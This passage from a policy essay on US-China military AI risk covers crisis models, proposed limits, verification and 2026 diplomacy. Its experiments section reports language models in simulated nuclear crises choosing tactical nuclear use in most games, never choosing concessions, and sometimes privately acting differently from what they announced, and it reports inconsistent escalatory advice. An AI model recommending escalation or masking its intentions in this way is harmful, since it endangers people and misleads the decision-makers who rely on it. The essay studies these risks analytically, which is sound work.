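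Sun also objects that a machine failure or one side's action rarely causes a crisis alone. More often, several actors misread each other. The Guam case supports him, because the software error only blanked some screens for ten minutes, and it led to a crisis because of the naval exercise and the officers' expectations. Sisson's model includes a response phase but doesn't explain why one government repairs the damage and another retaliates.

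Xiao (2025), in a reply to Sisson, sees the cause in the relationship between the two countries. The political scientist John Herz described the "security dilemma" in 1950: one state arms itself for protection, others can't be sure of its intentions and arm themselves too, and all end up less safe. Xiao sees many signs of this in the AI competition. For example, Washington presents its limits on technology exports to China as a matter of national security, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold back its development.

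Edelman writes in his Brookings essay that, around 2020, serious defence officials in both Washington and Beijing were close to convinced that the other side was giving AI control over nuclear launches, or a role close to it, even though people widely understood that the AI of the time was brittle and hard to explain.

Xiao sees rebuilding basic trust as the only viable way forward. Xiao welcomes Sisson's ranking as a starting point for discussion, but a ranking wouldn't remove the suspicion between the two countries. If negotiators decided to restrict swarms first, the country with the better swarms might well see that as an attempt to take away its advantage.

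Qi thinks the problem is "not simply" a security dilemma, because both countries want to use AI to change the military balance in their favour. Two states that only want to be safe could reassure each other by proving it, but better information about a rival that wants an advantage may confirm a state's fears. The PLA's requests fit Qi's view fairly well. Many are for ways to find American ships and submarines or to counter American space systems, though a country that expected to be attacked might ask for the same things.

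Sisson accepts that her model leaves out the technical detail and the political setting. She thinks most discussion of military AI is either too technical for policymakers to use or too abstract to yield general principles. Her model is deductive, so it starts from general categories and not from a collection of incidents. She wants it to help people from both countries structure their talks, and says its goal "is not to prove or to predict".

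This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about missing data, since negotiators can discuss categories before anyone has measured them. It is a weaker answer to Xiao, because a structure for talks helps only if the two governments are willing to hold them, and Sisson says it is meant for "when the time is right".

### Language models in simulated crises

Two experiments from 2026 provide some evidence about how AI behaves under pressure, which a deductive model does not. The evidence covers only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

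In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, for 329 turns in total. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 or so options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

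The game also included occasional accidents, in which the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and only that player knew of the change. This is close to Sisson's scenario of a crisis initiated by technical failure, where the other side sees the action but not its cause.

The models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games: Claude in 86%, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. After one model made a move at the nuclear level, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

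The results show that actions and responses can escalate quickly when language models control both sides. They don't show how much the accidents contributed, because about 18 of the 21 games had at least one, leaving too few without any for a useful comparison. The scenario also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No people played the same game, so it is hard to tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules.

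*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice AI models give on single decisions. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model advised and sometimes added sentences that stressed the danger or mentioned a nuclear strike. They gave each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, collecting about 380,000 answers.

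In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers, and was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

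The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. The researchers shuffled the options between attempts, so part of the disagreement may come from a preference for a certain position in the list, such as the first. Even so, a commander who asked the same question twice could easily get different advice. This adds to the difficulty with probabilities that Sisson raises, because the chance of bad advice depends on the model, the country and the wording of the question.

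Neither experiment can confirm or refute Sisson's model. The experiments are most relevant to its response phase, and only if leaders let language models influence their decisions. They reveal little about more specialized software, such as the system in the Guam case. Jensen and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions to make the answers easy to compare, not to imitate how a military would use AI. The study also had no opponent that responded to the language models, so it couldn't test the loop.

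The language of the prompts may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne's games were all in English. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. A Chinese officer would presumably ask in Chinese, and might get different advice than an American who asked the same question in English.

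## Proposed limits on military AI and whether they can work

The American and Chinese governments already accept one limit on AI in nuclear war. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Edelman recalls officials suspecting the other side of letting AI control launches, and the agreement may have reassured them.

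The promise covers only the final decision. AI can still interpret the warning data that reaches a president, rank the possible responses and recommend a strike. A leader could therefore keep the promise and still order a launch because software mistook birds for missiles. The promise also doesn't stop either side from using AI to attack the other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems by which leaders receive warning and order nuclear use. The statement doesn't cover conventional weapons, define "human control" or provide a way to check compliance.

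Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the statement an important point of agreement in February 2026. But she saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, Reuters reported (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).

### Kahl's eight measures

In his 2025 reply to Sisson, Kahl proposed eight measures that would go further. Most would help each side understand what the other's machines are doing, and two would restrict how the machines use force or interfere with nuclear systems.

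Kahl would have the two governments begin by drawing up a common list of the ways AI systems fail and the incidents that result. They would also agree on the meaning of Sisson's categories, such as accidental disruption and intentional destruction. A message explaining an accident can itself cause alarm if the two sides use its words differently.

They would also exchange the principles and procedures they use to test AI in surveillance, command and weapons, without sharing any code. Kania worried in 2020 that the PLA had published nothing about its testing. An American commander who knew how China tests its drones could better judge whether a stray drone had malfunctioned.

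Each side would announce peacetime exercises involving swarms or other autonomous systems, and afterwards share what it learned about safety. Several hundred drones taking off from the Chinese coast would look less like the start of a war if Beijing had announced them a week earlier, although an attacker could use such an announcement to disguise its preparations.

If a system caused unintended harm, officers would follow a standard procedure for contacting the other side. Both governments would promise not to use AI to fake or alter official messages and agree on ways to check that a text or voice is genuine. Without such checks, a forged call from a general could start a crisis, or officers might not believe a real call.

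Under the pledge, a person would have to authorize any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters, such as when a fighter intercepts a patrol aircraft or one warship shadows another. This would prevent a faulty system from firing the first shot on its own. The pledge would not apply in wartime, which should make it easier for armed forces to accept, but it would still affect weapons they already have. For example, an American destroyer with a Chinese ship close behind it could not leave its Phalanx gun in automatic mode unless the pledge had an exception for incoming missiles.

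Finally, the two countries would add to the 2024 statement a promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3. If the screens at a nuclear command post go dark, its officers may suspect that an enemy is about to destroy their weapons, and feel pressure to launch first.

### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

In September 2026, about two weeks before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed further limits in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both have taken part in the Track II dialogue.

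According to Baptista and Chen, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or strategically important infrastructure. Otherwise, a system that malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fell under someone else's control could start one.

Kahl's pledge would rule out all AI interference with the other side's nuclear command, control and communications, while Sisson's rule would still let a general order it. Her rule restricts the armed forces less and guards against accidents, but an attack that a general ordered could cause the same panic in a command post as an accidental one.

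Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

The effect of Sisson's rule depends on what counts as starting an attack. In the hypothetical exchange over Guam, the operators had approved the system's rules months before it flooded the Chinese server. If that approval counts, Sisson's rule would have allowed the attack. Requiring a person to approve each attack as it happens would be safer, but it would slow the defence down. The approving officer would also have to recognize the server as strategic infrastructure, and in the example nobody on the American side knew that it carried radar data.

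Even a careful attacker may find nuclear systems hard to avoid because, as Sun points out in his reply to Sisson, many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. O'Hanlon's advice for a war over Taiwan includes jamming the signals from Chinese satellites. If some of those satellites also served China's nuclear forces, American commanders who used AI to jam their signals would break Kahl's pledge. Sun thinks that separating the two kinds of system may be impractical or even counterproductive. He would rather give leaders better ways to judge, in real time, whether a system is being activated for a nuclear purpose.

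### What counts as human control

These proposals are based on the idea that a person in charge makes a system safer. Sun thinks the degree of control should depend on what the system does. He would keep a person in or on the loop for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations. Some surveillance and supply systems could gradually run without a person, as long as they are reliable and leave records that investigators can trace.

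This makes sense for a truck that delivers fuel. Surveillance is harder to separate from killing, because a drone that misidentifies a bus as a missile launcher passes the error on to whoever picks the targets. Sun's standard for nuclear command also seems too loose if he means it literally, since few leaders would want a missile to launch because a person on the loop had not objected in time.

Sun adds that many systems officially have a person in or on the loop who has little real opportunity to intervene. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the AI policy think tank IAPS, similarly argues that software that advises commanders can lead to mistaken targets or unintended escalation even when a person formally remains in control.

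Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks on the first day of the Iran campaign. If ten officers had divided those attacks among themselves and worked around the clock, each attack would have received about 14 minutes of one officer's time. That could be plenty for a radar station that analysts had watched for years, but far too little for a vehicle that had appeared that morning. A record of who approved each strike would not show whether the officer had spent enough time on it.

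Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) suggests that both governments extend the 2024 principle beyond nuclear weapons and formally acknowledge automation bias, since neither can assume it is immune. Extending the principle would make empty approvals a bigger problem, because armed forces make far more conventional decisions than nuclear ones and have less time for each.

Jiang wants a shared definition of meaningful human control so that the two countries can't use the same language to justify different degrees of autonomy. This is a real risk because, judging by China's 2018 position paper, China might already accept a weapon with an off switch, while the American glossary requires much more.

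A joint definition could be vague, a problem that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams avoided by writing separate glossaries. Negotiators could prevent this by specifying what an operator must be able to see, how much time they must have and how they can stop an attack, but the two armed forces would then have to reveal something about how their systems work.

### Whether either side could check

Arms control is easier when each side can count the other's weapons, for example by photographing missile silos from satellites. Kahl sees a "double-distinguishability problem" with AI. Software with military uses, such as tools for cyberattacks, is likely to be in both civilian and military networks. Within the armed forces, observers can hardly tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that doesn't. Photographs also can't show whether a drone waits for a person's approval before it fires.

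Inspectors could examine the drone's software instead, but they might also learn how it recognizes targets, and therefore how to fool it. Kahl expects that worries about espionage and security weaknesses could keep one or both governments out of such an agreement. Even a thorough inspection could be out of date the next day, because an update could change the drone's behaviour overnight.

In his 2018 Brookings essay, O'Hanlon doubted that treaties could stop autonomous weapons, because compliance would be hard to verify and because he expected the United States itself to have strong incentives to build them, including some that use lethal force under certain conditions. If he is right about those incentives, better inspections alone would not make a treaty work.

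Kahl suggests looking for "no-regrets" measures, which are worth taking even if verifiable agreements remain out of reach. The case for them is good where cheating does little harm. A government that shares a list of failure types loses almost nothing if its rival ignores the list. A navy that requires human approval in routine encounters also gives up little, since it rarely wants its weapons to fire in them.

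The promise about NC3 is harder to call "no-regrets", because a government that kept it while its rival secretly broke it could be at a serious disadvantage in a war, and might not discover the cheating until then.

Kahl also recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals during the Cold War. Their treaties are good evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate, but weaker evidence that they can limit military AI, because missiles and bombers are much easier to count than software.

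### The unanswered calls of 2023

Jiang's hotline would connect the two armed forces during an AI incident. One government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation before the other treated it as deliberate. In the Guam case, such a message might have prevented the Chinese response if the American commanders knew what their software had done.

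A military crisis line already exists, but Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on it in February 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. For this reason, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen cite, doubts that the line is useful. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Junior officers have little power to act on their own.

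Kahl's standard procedures might help a little. Leaders could approve the wording of a first message in advance and let a duty officer send it within minutes. That would reduce delay, but it would not help if Beijing chose to stay silent.

### Restraint without an agreement

O'Hanlon has also proposed a form of restraint that needs no cooperation from China or Russia. His book *The Senkaku Paradox* is named after a group of islands in the East China Sea that Japan administers and China claims. The United States has promised to help defend them. If Chinese troops landed there, the United States might have to choose between fighting a nuclear power over uninhabited islands and breaking its promise to Japan.

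In the book, O'Hanlon recommends a middle course he calls "integrated deterrence". The United States would answer a small seizure mainly with sanctions and other economic pressure. It would strengthen its defences nearby and might take limited military action elsewhere, but it would not rush into a direct counterattack. In his Brookings essay, O'Hanlon also leaves open whether a huge, direct NATO response to the capture of a Baltic village would be wise.

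This advice is not specific to AI, but a slower response would give governments time to find out whether a machine had failed. However, sanctions can take months or years to hurt, they would also harm the American economy if the target were China, and the aggressor might keep what it had taken. The approach suits the seizure of a village or an island better than a sudden cyberattack, because officers at an air-defence command whose screens have just failed have to decide what to do long before sanctions could work.

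### What governments have agreed

After Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open official talks on AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed in September that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not include export controls on chips. Omitting them probably made the talks easier, but they are one of the main sources of the mistrust that Xiao describes. The two sides held the discussions as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

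*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the Washington summit later that month ended without a formal AI agreement. A White House fact sheet nevertheless listed two results: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would meet again by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China's State Council announcing both in almost the same words. The most obvious difference was that the White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

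The channel is much vaguer than Jiang's hotline. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using it. In mid-November the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent spoke of warnings about serious incidents involving a country's AI models, a description that may not cover a military drone that strays across a border.

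The choice of staff matters because China and the United States divide the work differently. China's Foreign Ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons. The White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other US agencies share responsibility for AI.

Lonergan describes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that lower the risk of misreading the other side without limiting weapons. Neither includes verification or enforcement. Most of Kahl's proposals are of the same kind, so the two governments could adopt them without first solving the problem of inspections.

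Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That commitment goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear promise.

But Bessent also gave a narrower version, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). The word "major" is open to wide interpretation. The Pentagon's 2023 directive permits weapons that attack without further human action, so unless American policy changes, a single strike by such a weapon presumably doesn't count as major.

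It is unclear whether the Track II dialogue contributed to any of this. Jiang had proposed an incident hotline shortly before the Washington summit, and Baptista and Chen report that the dialogue's work helps inform official discussions. But they also reported in mid-September that neither government had publicly endorsed the new proposals, and officials could have taken the idea of a hotline from the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963.

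Wider international talks have produced even less. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Two days later, on 21 November, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had wanted to start negotiating a rulebook to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

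About 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 parties can block a decision. The outcome fits O'Hanlon's argument about incentives, since countries that make these weapons want to remain free to develop them.
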